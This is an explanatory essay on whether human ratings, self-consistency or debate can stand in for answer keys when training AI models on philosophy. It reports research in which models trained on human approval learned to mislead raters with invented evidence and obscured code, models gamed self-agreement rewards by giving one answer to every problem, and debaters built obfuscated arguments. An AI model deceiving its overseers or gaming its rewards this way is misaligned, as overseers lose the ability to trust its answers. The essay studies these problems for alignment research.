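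People approved of more of the models' answers after training, but the models had not become better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent on the reading questions, and from 29.6 to 47.9 percent on the programs. Nobody had asked the models to deceive, but on the reading questions they had learned to defend wrong options with invented or selectively chosen evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. Their faulty programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the simple checks that people tried.

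How much of this would happen in ordinary training is in dispute. Researchers who later reviewed the experiment's code reported on the forum LessWrong that serious bugs had made the set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they no longer found the effect. They didn't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. The error rates are therefore best read as an example of what can happen when winning approval is easier for a model than getting the answer right, not as an estimate of how often this happens.

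Both teams in the dispute had answer keys, so they could count the wrong answers that people had accepted. Without the keys, the original team would have known only that people approved of more answers after training, which would also happen if the training had succeeded. A developer training a model to write essays on free will would have no answer key, and so would see only the rise in approval.

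Raters would catch more faults if they had more than a few minutes to check a program or an argument. But a hidden fault in a program eventually causes a crash or a wrong output, while one in a philosophical argument can go unnoticed until someone thinks of the right counterexample. In 1963, a two-and-a-half-page paper by Edmund Gettier convinced most philosophers that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. A few years earlier, a careful philosopher could easily have given high marks to an essay that assumed justified true belief was enough.

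Developers can measure part of the problem by inserting errors into sound essays, such as an equivocation or a misreported objection, and counting how many raters notice. This would give them some known flaws in arguments to test raters against, even without known answers about the conclusions, and would show which raters are more reliable. The test would cover only the kinds of error that someone already knows how to make. A model trained for long enough against the same raters is likely to produce other kinds that they miss.

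## Whether consistency can stand in for correct answers

Since human raters can miss bad arguments, some researchers drop the raters and score answers by their consistency with one another. Consistency here can mean two things. Answer agreement is how often repeated samples from one model, or answers from several models, match. Logical consistency is whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are compatible under the rules of logic and probability. A model can have perfect answer agreement and still be logically inconsistent, for example if its outputs always state that all killing is wrong and also always state that killing in self-defence is permissible.

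### Rewarding the most common answer

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for agreement among its own answers. In this method, called test-time reinforcement learning, the model trains on the questions of the test it is about to take, without seeing the answers. It responds to each mathematics problem 64 times, and a program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the most common one. The model then trains on half of the responses, each with a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common one and 0 if it doesn't.

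This worked well in mathematics. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent correct, and on another set, MATH-500, it improved from 46.7 to 83.4 percent. After training, it was also more accurate than its majority vote had been at the start, so it had done more than memorise its votes. But on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, its score fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent, and five other models gained only one to five points.

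The success in mathematics is partly due to what Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". Early in training on AIME, the most common answer was right only 37 percent of the time, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were scattered over many numbers, and even the most common answer made up only about 17 percent of responses. So when the most common answer was wrong, most of the wrong responses still didn't match it and correctly received a reward of zero.

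Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give another part of the explanation. A model uses the same parameters for every problem, and in a typical batch the reward on any one problem accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. Errors in the rewards cancel if they push the parameters in unrelated directions. To test this, they flipped 20 percent of the correct labels at random, and the average update still pointed the right way. When they flipped the same share by a single rule based on response length, the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means that the two point the same way. When they flipped 31 percent by that rule, the cosine was negative, which means that training would have made the model worse.

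### Agreement about free will

Suppose a developer uses the same reward on the question of free will, and the model's answers split as philosophers' did in the 2020 survey, including 59 percent for compatibilism and 11 percent for no free will. In 64 samples, compatibilism will almost certainly be the most common answer. Every compatibilist essay then gets a reward of 1, even if its arguments are terrible, and every other essay gets 0. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that majority voting discards minority answers regardless of their quality.

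If compatibilism is true, all of these rewards are correct. If nobody has free will, about 70 percent of them are wrong, because the compatibilist essays get a reward and the essays with the right answer don't. Few rewards are correct by luck here because there are few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question where the majority is wrong, every reward is wrong.

In both cases, the developer would see the average reward start at 0.59 and rise towards 1 as the model learned to give the compatibilist answer every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that this kind of training drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is true.

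When the split is closer, chance also affects which answer wins. On the teletransporter question, 40 percent of philosophers chose death and 35 percent survival. If a model's answers split the same way, death would win a 64-sample vote only about two-thirds of the time. Training reinforces whichever answer wins, so if survival won a few early votes, the model could come to favor it.

The errors are also less likely to cancel than in mathematics. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail where many people share a misconception. If philosophers as a group trust their intuitions about strange cases too much, their mistakes about teletransporters, trolleys and knowledge may all be in the same direction, like the labels flipped by a single rule. Even in mathematics, where the errors did cancel from step to step, a model trained on correct answers did better than one trained on its own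 votes. The first model's majority vote was right on 84.5 percent of MATH-500, and the second's on 77.2 percent.

### How a model learns to agree with itself

A model rewarded for consistency can learn to give the same answer whatever the question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 17,000 competition problems, rewarding answers that matched its own majority vote. Its accuracy on other tests at first rose as fast as that of a model trained on the correct answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. As the researchers point out, this strategy is optimal because the reward depends only on whether the answers match.

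He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that performance rose and then fell with every reward they tried that came from the model's own answers or confidence. But training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more collapsed. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this difference to parameters that move the answers to all problems in the same direction, such as toward short answers or a particular number. These parameters receive a training signal from every problem, while a parameter that matters for only one problem receives a signal from that problem alone. With enough problems, the shared preference grows faster than the model can settle on an answer to each problem separately.

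In Ding's simplest model, with yes-or-no problems and three samples of each, a shared habit grows as long as the AI answers "yes" between 21 and 79 percent of the time. It doesn't grow in more confident AIs. If this carries over to real systems, philosophy is a bad subject for the method, since an AI that reproduces philosophers' disagreements would start inside that range on many questions. It might end up always taking the naturalistic side, or always the middle position. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports a small experiment with 64 multiple-choice questions in which the AI mostly settled on one letter for all of them.

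The known remedies mostly depend on correct answers or on the model's original opinions. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training at peak accuracy because they had correct answers to a small set of problems and could see when accuracy on them fell. They also had some success with fixed labels taken from the original model's votes, and with training on only the easiest third of the problems. On free will, the fixed label would be compatibilism, and the easy questions would be those the model already answered consistently. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to correct popular wrong answers, but philosophy has no such verifier.

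### Testing for contradictions

Logical consistency is harder to fake, because a model has to give different answers to different questions and make them fit. ACCoRD, a benchmark by Cooper and colleagues that forms part of their index, measures it on conceptual questions. One of its tests asks a model for the probability of a claim A, and separately asks another copy of the model for the probability that A and a further claim B are both true. The answers must satisfy

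$$P(A) \ge P(A \text{ and } B)$$

because B can't be true along with A unless A is true.

Let A be "insects feel pain" and B be "it is wrong to kill insects for convenience". Suppose a model gives A a probability of 30 percent and gives A and B together 40 percent. Someone betting at these odds would pay 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if both claims are true, and sell for 30 cents a ticket worth a dollar if A is true. This leaves them 10 cents down. They can't win it back, because whenever the ticket they bought pays out, they owe a dollar on the one they sold. If A is true and B is false, they lose another dollar. Nobody will ever settle such a bet, but the example shows that the two probabilities can't both be right, whichever claims are true.

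ACCoRD has 18 types of constraint, all using either probabilities or preference orderings. A model wrote nearly 14,000 individual constraints, and an automated checker reviewed them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the index. A score of 100 means perfect consistency. The best models were still well below that in August 2026, and Cooper and colleagues are very uncertain when models will reach it. By contrast, *LogiConBench* reports that leading models already exceeded 95 percent on earlier tests of logical consistency. The scores may differ partly because ACCoRD puts related questions to separate copies of a model, so neither copy can adjust its answer to fit the other's.

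*Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether models ought to meet such standards, because their training text contradicts itself and it isn't clear that they have degrees of belief. But a developer who wants to use a model's stated probabilities needs them to be consistent with each other, whatever is going on inside the model. Other tests also rely on consistency. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) reverses a claim and every number attached to it, so that arithmetic alone determines the right response.

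A high consistency score doesn't make a model's views true, since someone who accepts every part of a well-worked-out but false theory can be perfectly consistent. There is also some evidence that more consistent models can be less accurate. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something, such as an example of a concept, and later to judge whether it fitted. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more physician-confirmed medical mistakes. This is a correlation across ten models in one field, and it concerns a looser kind of consistency than ACCoRD's, but it is a reason not to use consistency as a proxy for accuracy.

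### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got more out of consistency by adding another ingredient. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a list of unlabelled claims and searches for the set of "true" and "false" labels that maximises

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}) - I(D)$$

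Here $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ is its label. The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well a base model can guess each label after seeing the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Without the penalty for contradictions, labeling every claim true could score very well.

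There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all. ICM usually starts with eight random labels and adds others one at a time. After each addition, it fixes any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps changes that raise the score. It also keeps some that lower it, so that it can escape a bad start, but does this less often as the search continues. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

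The table compares the accuracy of Llama models trained this way with that of the same models trained on external labels. The last column shows results for CCS, an older method that searches a model's internals for a signal that satisfies simple rules of logical consistency.

| Task | ICM | Outside labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) | 67.0% |
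| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human ratings) | 53.0% |

The researchers also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another reward model scored it about as high on average as an assistant trained on high-quality human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety but lower scores for mathematics and coding.

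Mutual predictability accounts for nearly all of the method's success. Wen and colleagues found that without the logical rules, the method's best results were often just as good, but it was more likely to give everything the same label. The weak results of CCS fit this conclusion, though CCS differs in other ways too. A critique that Wen and colleagues cite explains that logic alone falls short because many features of text besides truth also satisfy the rules.

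ICM can only bring out a concept that the base model already has. To show this, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to pick the better poem, and ICM did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) states more generally that methods like this work when the pretrained model's expectations are a good approximation to whatever produced the real data. This condition evidently holds for school mathematics, because the sums people write down are mostly correct.

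Of the three tasks, the one on human preferences is closest to philosophy, and its "right" answer was the majority view of four people. ICM predicted that view better than training on single ratings did. The result is impressive, but it measures how well the model predicts what people like.

Suppose a developer ran ICM on a list of moral claims. A model that sees several utilitarian labels can easily predict the next one, and the same is true of strict Kantian labels. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 90 percent, the logarithms of those probabilities sum to about −0.4 for either doctrine. For a mixed view, where the model gives each label only 60 percent, the sum is about −2.0. ICM would therefore score both doctrines above the mixed view, but it would not rank either doctrine above the other. A developer who treated predictable labels as a good sign would be assuming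 that the moral truth is systematic. Perhaps it is, but many moral philosophers deny this.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Take Schwitzgebel and Cushman's cases of switching the boxcar onto the sidetrack and pushing the hiker into its path. Many people find each of these claims plausible:

- Switching is permissible.
- Pushing is wrong.
- There is no moral difference between switching and pushing, since one person dies and five live either way.

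At least one must be false, so the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2. (The expected number of false claims is 3 minus the total, and it has to be at least 1.) Imagine a model that gives each claim 80 percent, for a total of 2.4. Here are four ways to fix this:

| | Switching is permissible | Pushing is wrong | No moral difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 80% | 80% | 2.4 |
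| Doubt that pushing is wrong | 80% | 40% | 80% | 2.0 |
| Doubt that switching is permissible | 40% | 80% | 80% | 2.0 |
| Doubt that they are alike | 80% | 80% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Doubt everything a little | 67% | 67% | 67% | 2.0 |

All four get full marks for consistency, and the first three have serious defenders. Utilitarians think pushing is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to make the trolley problem famous, came to think that a bystander must not divert the trolley. Believers in the doctrine of double effect think the acts differ because pushing uses the hiker's death as a means.

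Asking for the smallest change doesn't help, because the changes in each repair add up to 40 percentage points. The last repair is the smallest when measured by squared changes, but that is because squaring penalises large changes, not because of anything about trolleys.

Actual training would still have to lower the probability of at least one claim. Suppose the developer penalises the excess over 2, and each claim's probability has its own adjustable score inside the model. A training step then lowers each probability $p$ in proportion to $(p(1-p))^2$. If the model starts at 90, 80 and 70 percent instead, the claim at 70 percent falls more than five times as fast as the claim at 90. The model therefore keeps the beliefs it holds most firmly, which after imitation learning are mostly the ones its training text asserted most regularly. *VAL-Bench* (2025) suggests doing something like this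 on purpose, using the variation in the training data to decide how firmly a model should hold each belief. That might be sensible for beliefs about vaccines, but in the trolley case it would mean giving up whichever of the three claims was least popular.

### Where the contradictions come from

A model can pick up such a contradiction from authors who never contradict themselves. Suppose it learns from three of them:

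| | Switching is permissible | Pushing is wrong | No moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | yes | no | yes |
| Opponent of both acts | no | yes | yes |
| Believer in double effect | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Several authors can each be consistent while their majority views on individual claims, taken together, are inconsistent. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, showed that this happens to language models. They trained models on texts by artificial authors whose beliefs they had specified, and found that the models combined the authors' judgments sentence by sentence, roughly in proportion to how often each judgment appeared.

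Probabilities of two-thirds for each claim would still be consistent, because they add up to 2 and at most two of the three claims can be true. The contradiction appears when the model turns these probabilities into firm verdicts, as a reward for majority answers trains it to do. Applied to each claim separately, that reward would train this model to say yes to all three every time. Its answers to each claim would then agree perfectly from one attempt to the next, even though the three answers can't all be right.

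Betz and Richardson reduced contradictions in the models' beliefs by having the models write texts and then training them on those texts. In a later experiment, reported in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), they found that such training also gradually brought models' degrees of belief into line with probability theory. These results are encouraging about consistency, but they don't show that a model trained on real moral philosophy would give up the mistaken claim when two claims conflict.

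### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium, the method many philosophers would say they use, inspired this remedy. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) recounts that Nelson Goodman proposed it to justify the principles of inductive logic and that John Rawls made it popular in ethics. A person starts with judgments about particular cases and looks for general principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgment clash, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until the principles and judgments agree.

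*Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* describes a formal version, in which a person has commitments $C$ and a theory $T$, and tries to maximise

$$Z = \alpha_A A(C,T) + \alpha_S S(T) + \alpha_F F(C \mid C_0)$$

$A$ measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, $S$ how systematic the theory is, and $F$ how faithful the commitments are to the initial ones, $C_0$. The $\alpha$s are weights. The last term penalizes moving away from the person's initial commitments, a penalty that ACCoRD lacks.

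Suppose someone starts with the commitments that switching the trolley is permissible and pushing the man is wrong. Utilitarianism scores 1 for system, and double effect scores 0.6 because it is more complicated. Utilitarianism requires giving up one of the two commitments, so it scores 0.5 for faithfulness, while double effect scores 1. Both account fully for the commitments that remain. Utilitarianism then wins if system has more than 1.25 times the weight of faithfulness, and otherwise double effect wins. A flat ban on killing is as simple as utilitarianism and also gives up one commitment, so the two tie under any weights. People who use different weights or start with different commitments can therefore all follow the method correctly and still disagree.

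The philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks false but coherent accounts are harder to construct than they might seem. In passages quoted in *Understanding* (2026), she says that people who make things up can get their beliefs about the world to fit together, but those beliefs then clash with their beliefs about, for example, how they came to hold them. A conspiracy theorist has to ignore a great deal that they would normally count as evidence. This is a good reason to test models on large and varied sets of beliefs, including beliefs about which methods are reliable. Such tests help less with trolley problems, because utilitarians and their opponents also disagree about how far to trust intuitions about cases, and each side's view of the method fits its view of the acts. Elgin wants an account to be constrained by evidence as well as coherent. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical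 modelling* (2026) attributes a similar position to Donald Davidson, who held that beliefs need outside constraints as well as coherence with each other.

### When coherence is a sign of truth

In the early 2000s Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Erik Olsson, used probability theory to ask when coherent reports are more likely to be true. Suppose that several equally reliable sources each report a different claim, and that none of them influences another. Let $a_i$ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly $i$ of the claims are false, and let $x$ be how likely a source is to report a false claim, relative to a true one. Every false claim multiplies the chance of hearing these reports by $x$, so the probability that everything reported is true becomes

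$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x^2 + \dots}$$

Two sets of three claims each have a 10 percent chance of being entirely true before any reports come in. In set one, there is a 15 percent chance that exactly one claim is false and a 75 percent chance that all three are false. In set two, there is a 90 percent chance that exactly two are false. With good sources ($x = 0.1$), the reports raise the probability that every claim is true to 86 percent for set one and 92 percent for set two. With poor sources ($x = 0.5$), they raise it to only 37 and 31 percent, so the order reverses. No single ranking of the two sets by how well their claims fit together could match both results. Bovens and Hartmann, as well as Olsson, proved general versions of this result, showing that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent set is more likely to be true, even when everything else is equal.

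Olsson also stressed that agreement counts as evidence only if each source has some credibility of its own and the sources are independent of one another. If witnesses are as likely to say something when it is false as when it is true, their agreement doesn't make it more probable, however many of them there are. A single model's answers all come from the same parameters and training text, so they are far from independent, and training the model to be consistent makes them even less independent.

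### Ten models with one answer

Agreement among separately built models is stronger evidence when the models reach their answers independently. Suppose models from ten companies all conclude that nobody has free will. Suppose also that each model answers such yes-or-no questions correctly 60 percent of the time, and that both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If the models are independent, their unanimous answer is 98 percent likely to be right. If they all take their answer from one common source, it is only 60 percent likely to be right.

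The correct result is presumably between these two, but it isn't the midpoint. The table shows how the result changes with the probability that all the models rely on a common source.

| Chance of a common source | Chance that the unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 60% |

Even a 1 percent chance that the models' answers have a common source removes most of the value of their agreement as evidence, because ten independent models that are each right 60 percent of the time would seldom all agree. When they do agree, a common source is a likely explanation. If that source is more often wrong than right, unanimity is evidence that the answer is false. Under the same condition, Condorcet's theorem implies that the majority is probably wrong.

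Developers train their models on much of the same public text, post-train them in similar ways, and sometimes use one model's output to train another. We would therefore expect models to often agree with each other where philosophers don't, as Freeborn found. Even the models' shared preference for vegetarianism or veganism, which isn't the most common view among philosophers, could come from what people publish about eating meat.

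Convergence would be stronger evidence if the models had less in common. A developer could train one model mainly on analytic philosophy, another on Buddhist and Hindu philosophy, and a third on text with the explicit philosophy removed, then see whether they reached the same conclusions. Any agreement might still reflect what the writers of the training texts shared, since they all had human brains and their traditions have influenced one another. But it would rule out some of the more mundane explanations. It would also help if the models converged on a new argument rather than a verdict, since people could then examine the argument themselves.

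### Counting errors without an answer key

Consistency tests can show that a model is wrong even when no one knows the right answer. Suppose a model accepts all three claims in each of 100 inconsistent sets like the one about trolleys, and no claim appears in more than one set. Then at least 100 of its 300 answers are wrong, so its accuracy on them can't exceed 67 percent.

The test is most useful when the model hasn't trained on it. A model that gave every claim a probability of 50 percent would pass both the insect test and the trolley test, so rewarding models for passing such tests might teach them to be evasive. ACCoRD's varied constraints make evasion harder, since three mutually exclusive views can't each have a probability of 50 percent.

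Even a perfect consistency test would show only how many errors there are, or a minimum number, and which sets of claims contain them. Someone would still have to decide which of the three claims about trolleys is false. The most promising place to look is the argument that pushing is worse than switching because it uses someone's death as a means, and a consistency test can't determine whether that argument is good.

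## Whether debate can stand in for correct answers

A developer could test the argument about using someone's death as a means by having an able opponent attack it in front of a judge. Debate makes this a training method. Two models argue opposite sides, and the judge's verdict is the reward. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a bad argument alone, because the opposing model is rewarded for pointing it out.

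### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method while working at OpenAI. One game goes like this:

1. Both models receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They can both give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the model that said the most useful true thing.
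5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

Training makes both debaters more likely to repeat what wins. They are usually copies of one model, so they stay evenly matched. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the opening answer, since a model that has learned which answers hold up under criticism should start with one of those. The judge doesn't improve during training, just as the raters don't in RLHF, but the judge has help from an opposing debater that does improve.

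Irving and colleagues state openly that the method assumes lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy for both models, because an equally capable opponent will expose a liar. They treat the assumption as something to test, and expect the answer to depend on the judge and the subject.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

Their theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. Imagine replacing the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, so that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The questions it can answer by itself form the class P. If a powerful model proposes a solution and the program only has to check it, the two can answer any question in the class NP, such as whether a very large Sudoku has a solution. A second model can then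 raise objections, the first can reply, and so on. The first model, Alice, wins with perfect play if

$$\exists x_0 \, \forall x_1 \, \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

In words, Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever her opponent Bob replies, she can make a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts her answer to the question $q$. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, this covers everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. The game of Go illustrates the same idea. A novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score after another professional has done their best to punish it.

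Counting prime numbers illustrates the narrowing. Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100. There are 25, but the judge doesn't want to test a hundred numbers. Alice has to say how many of her 26 are in each half of the range. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
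|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to do some addition and check whether 91 is prime. 91 is 7 times 13, so Bob wins. If Alice had said 25 and split it honestly, Bob would have had no wrong figure to point to. This debate took six splits, and one about the primes up to a billion would take about thirty.

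### When the last claim is an intuition

Now suppose Alice and Bob debate whether utilitarianism is true, and Alice argues that it is. Bob objects that a utilitarian surgeon would have to kill a healthy visitor if the visitor's organs could save five dying patients. Alice replies that people would then stop trusting hospitals, so more would die. Bob stipulates that nobody will find out. Alice accepts that killing the visitor would then be right, and says it seems wrong only because our feelings developed in a world where secrets tend to come out. Bob insists that it would still be wrong.

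This debate has also narrowed the question. The point about trust is no longer at issue, so the judge only has to assess the claim that it is wrong to kill one person secretly to save five. But the judge can't check that claim with a calculation like dividing 91 by 7. A judge who finds the claim obvious will choose Bob, and one who distrusts such intuitions will choose Alice. Cooper and colleagues observe that objections of this type will always appeal to intuition, whereas the objection that utilitarianism struggles with infinite amounts of well-being can be very hard to dispute.

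Suppose that 70 percent of judges share Bob's intuition and no argument moves them. A model that rejects utilitarianism will then win 70 percent of its debates against one that accepts it. Because the models choose their own opening answers, both will learn to reject utilitarianism, whether or not it is true. The trained model will be more one-sided than the judges were, as happened with RLHF at a low $\beta$.

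Another rule that Irving and colleagues propose causes trouble in ethics. A debater loses if the opponent exposes one flaw, even when the debater's other points were good. This lets a short debate stand in for a long argument, and it works for the primes because one wrong count proves that the total is wrong. But nearly every general moral theory has some implication that most people find repugnant. If judges treat any such implication as a fatal flaw, whoever defends a theory will lose, and models will learn not to propose one.

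Irving and colleagues wrote that one could easily believe that debate works for telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where people may not give up mistaken moral feelings. Their theorem doesn't address this doubt, because it assumes a judge who makes no mistakes about the last claim in a debate.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, who lack it, and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was flawed, although neither could find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

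Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test shows it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. Bob could identify the false half in the debate about the primes up to 100 because he knew the true counts, but here he can only say that one of the two claims is false.

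Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that the judge could learn to reject that particular trick, but they could build less recognisable versions for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater argues for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if it is wrong, then repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, the debater accumulates false assumptions from which almost anything follows, though most individual steps still look fine. If one step in 200 is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it, and an honest argument of the same length would look much the same.

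Philosophers have long known arguments like this. Zeno argued that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise with a head start, because whenever he reaches the place where it was, it has moved on. People argued for some two thousand years about which step was wrong, but they could reject the argument anyway because everyone could see that its conclusion was false. If the conclusion had been about free will, a judge couldn't have told whether the argument was a trick or a discovery.

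Barnes and Christiano proposed a more promising way to handle ambiguity. A debater may use "free" in one sense early on and later claim to have meant another. Their rules let the opponent ask a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement, what it meant. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't choose a meaning to suit the attacks made there. This would make equivocation, a common fault in philosophy, harder to get away with.

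### The prover and the estimator

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) address obfuscation by changing Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, she earns a reward proportional to his error. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

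Suppose Alice splits the possible factors of a large number into 100 ranges and claims of each that it contains no factor. Exactly one does, but neither player knows which. Bob gives each of her claims a 99 percent probability but says that one of them is false. Whichever range Alice picks, her claim about it is almost certainly true, so Bob is off by one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. If she does the same at the next level, his error will be at most one in 10,000. Bob can therefore win without finding the flaw.

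The drawback is that Bob can also cast doubt on a sound argument by giving many subclaims slightly low probabilities. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that if the chance of error in each subclaim is at most $\varepsilon$, the chance of error in the conclusion is at most $\rho\varepsilon$, for some fairly small number $\rho$. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument that fails if any one of its 100 steps is false has a $\rho$ of 100. With three levels of subclaims, a useful training signal requires on the order of $\rho^3$ debates, which is 64 for the drug claim and a million for the 100-step argument.

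Alice must also be able to answer all her own subclaims correctly. If she knows that her conclusion is true but has only an unstable argument for it, the protocol rejects the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to reject all unstable arguments because the protocol can't tell which ones have true conclusions. The first version of their theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of them later found and fixed the mistake.

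Many philosophical arguments would meet the stability condition. An argument with three essential premises has a $\rho$ of only 3, and a case built from twenty considerations, none of them decisive, could be stable too. The last round is a harder problem, because human judgment is correct by definition in the theorem, and a human asked about the surgeon and the visitor will again report an intuition.

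### Debates with the evidence hidden

Experimenters have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers, and in the early experiments the debaters could also see evidence that the judge couldn't. Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time. When the programs took turns choosing the six, the right digit won 88.9 percent of the time.

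Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a passage and quote from it to a judge who couldn't read it. Judges reached 75.6 percent accuracy with debate, compared with 92.5 percent for a judge with the passage. The researchers also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer whether or not it is right. Judges became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters, but less accurate when they selected for more persuasive consultants. This is good evidence that an opponent can make persuasion safer. Arnesen and colleagues also reported in 2024 that training models on debates against themselves improved their judge's accuracy on questions of this kind.

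These debaters had something close to an answer key, because they could often settle the question by quoting the passage. The question of whether people have free will has no such passage, and a debater who believes they don't can only offer evidence that the judge could already have read. The results may therefore show that debate is good at bringing out facts the judge can't see, which would help little with philosophy.

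### Debates with the evidence in view

Debate has a weaker record when the judge sees all the information. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones on mathematics, programming and logic. Debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

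*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a plausible reason for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairings where it made no difference, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and leave open whether the pattern holds in subjects without a verifier.

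Both conditions cause problems in philosophy. Without an answer key, a developer can't measure whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising true conclusions. A judge can check some objections, such as that an author has misquoted Hume or drawn an invalid inference. But when the objection is that a premise is implausible, the judge can only rely on their own sense of what is plausible.

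In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues later used debate to train a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. In this training, they used the correct answers only to measure progress. When the judge scored solutions without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap.

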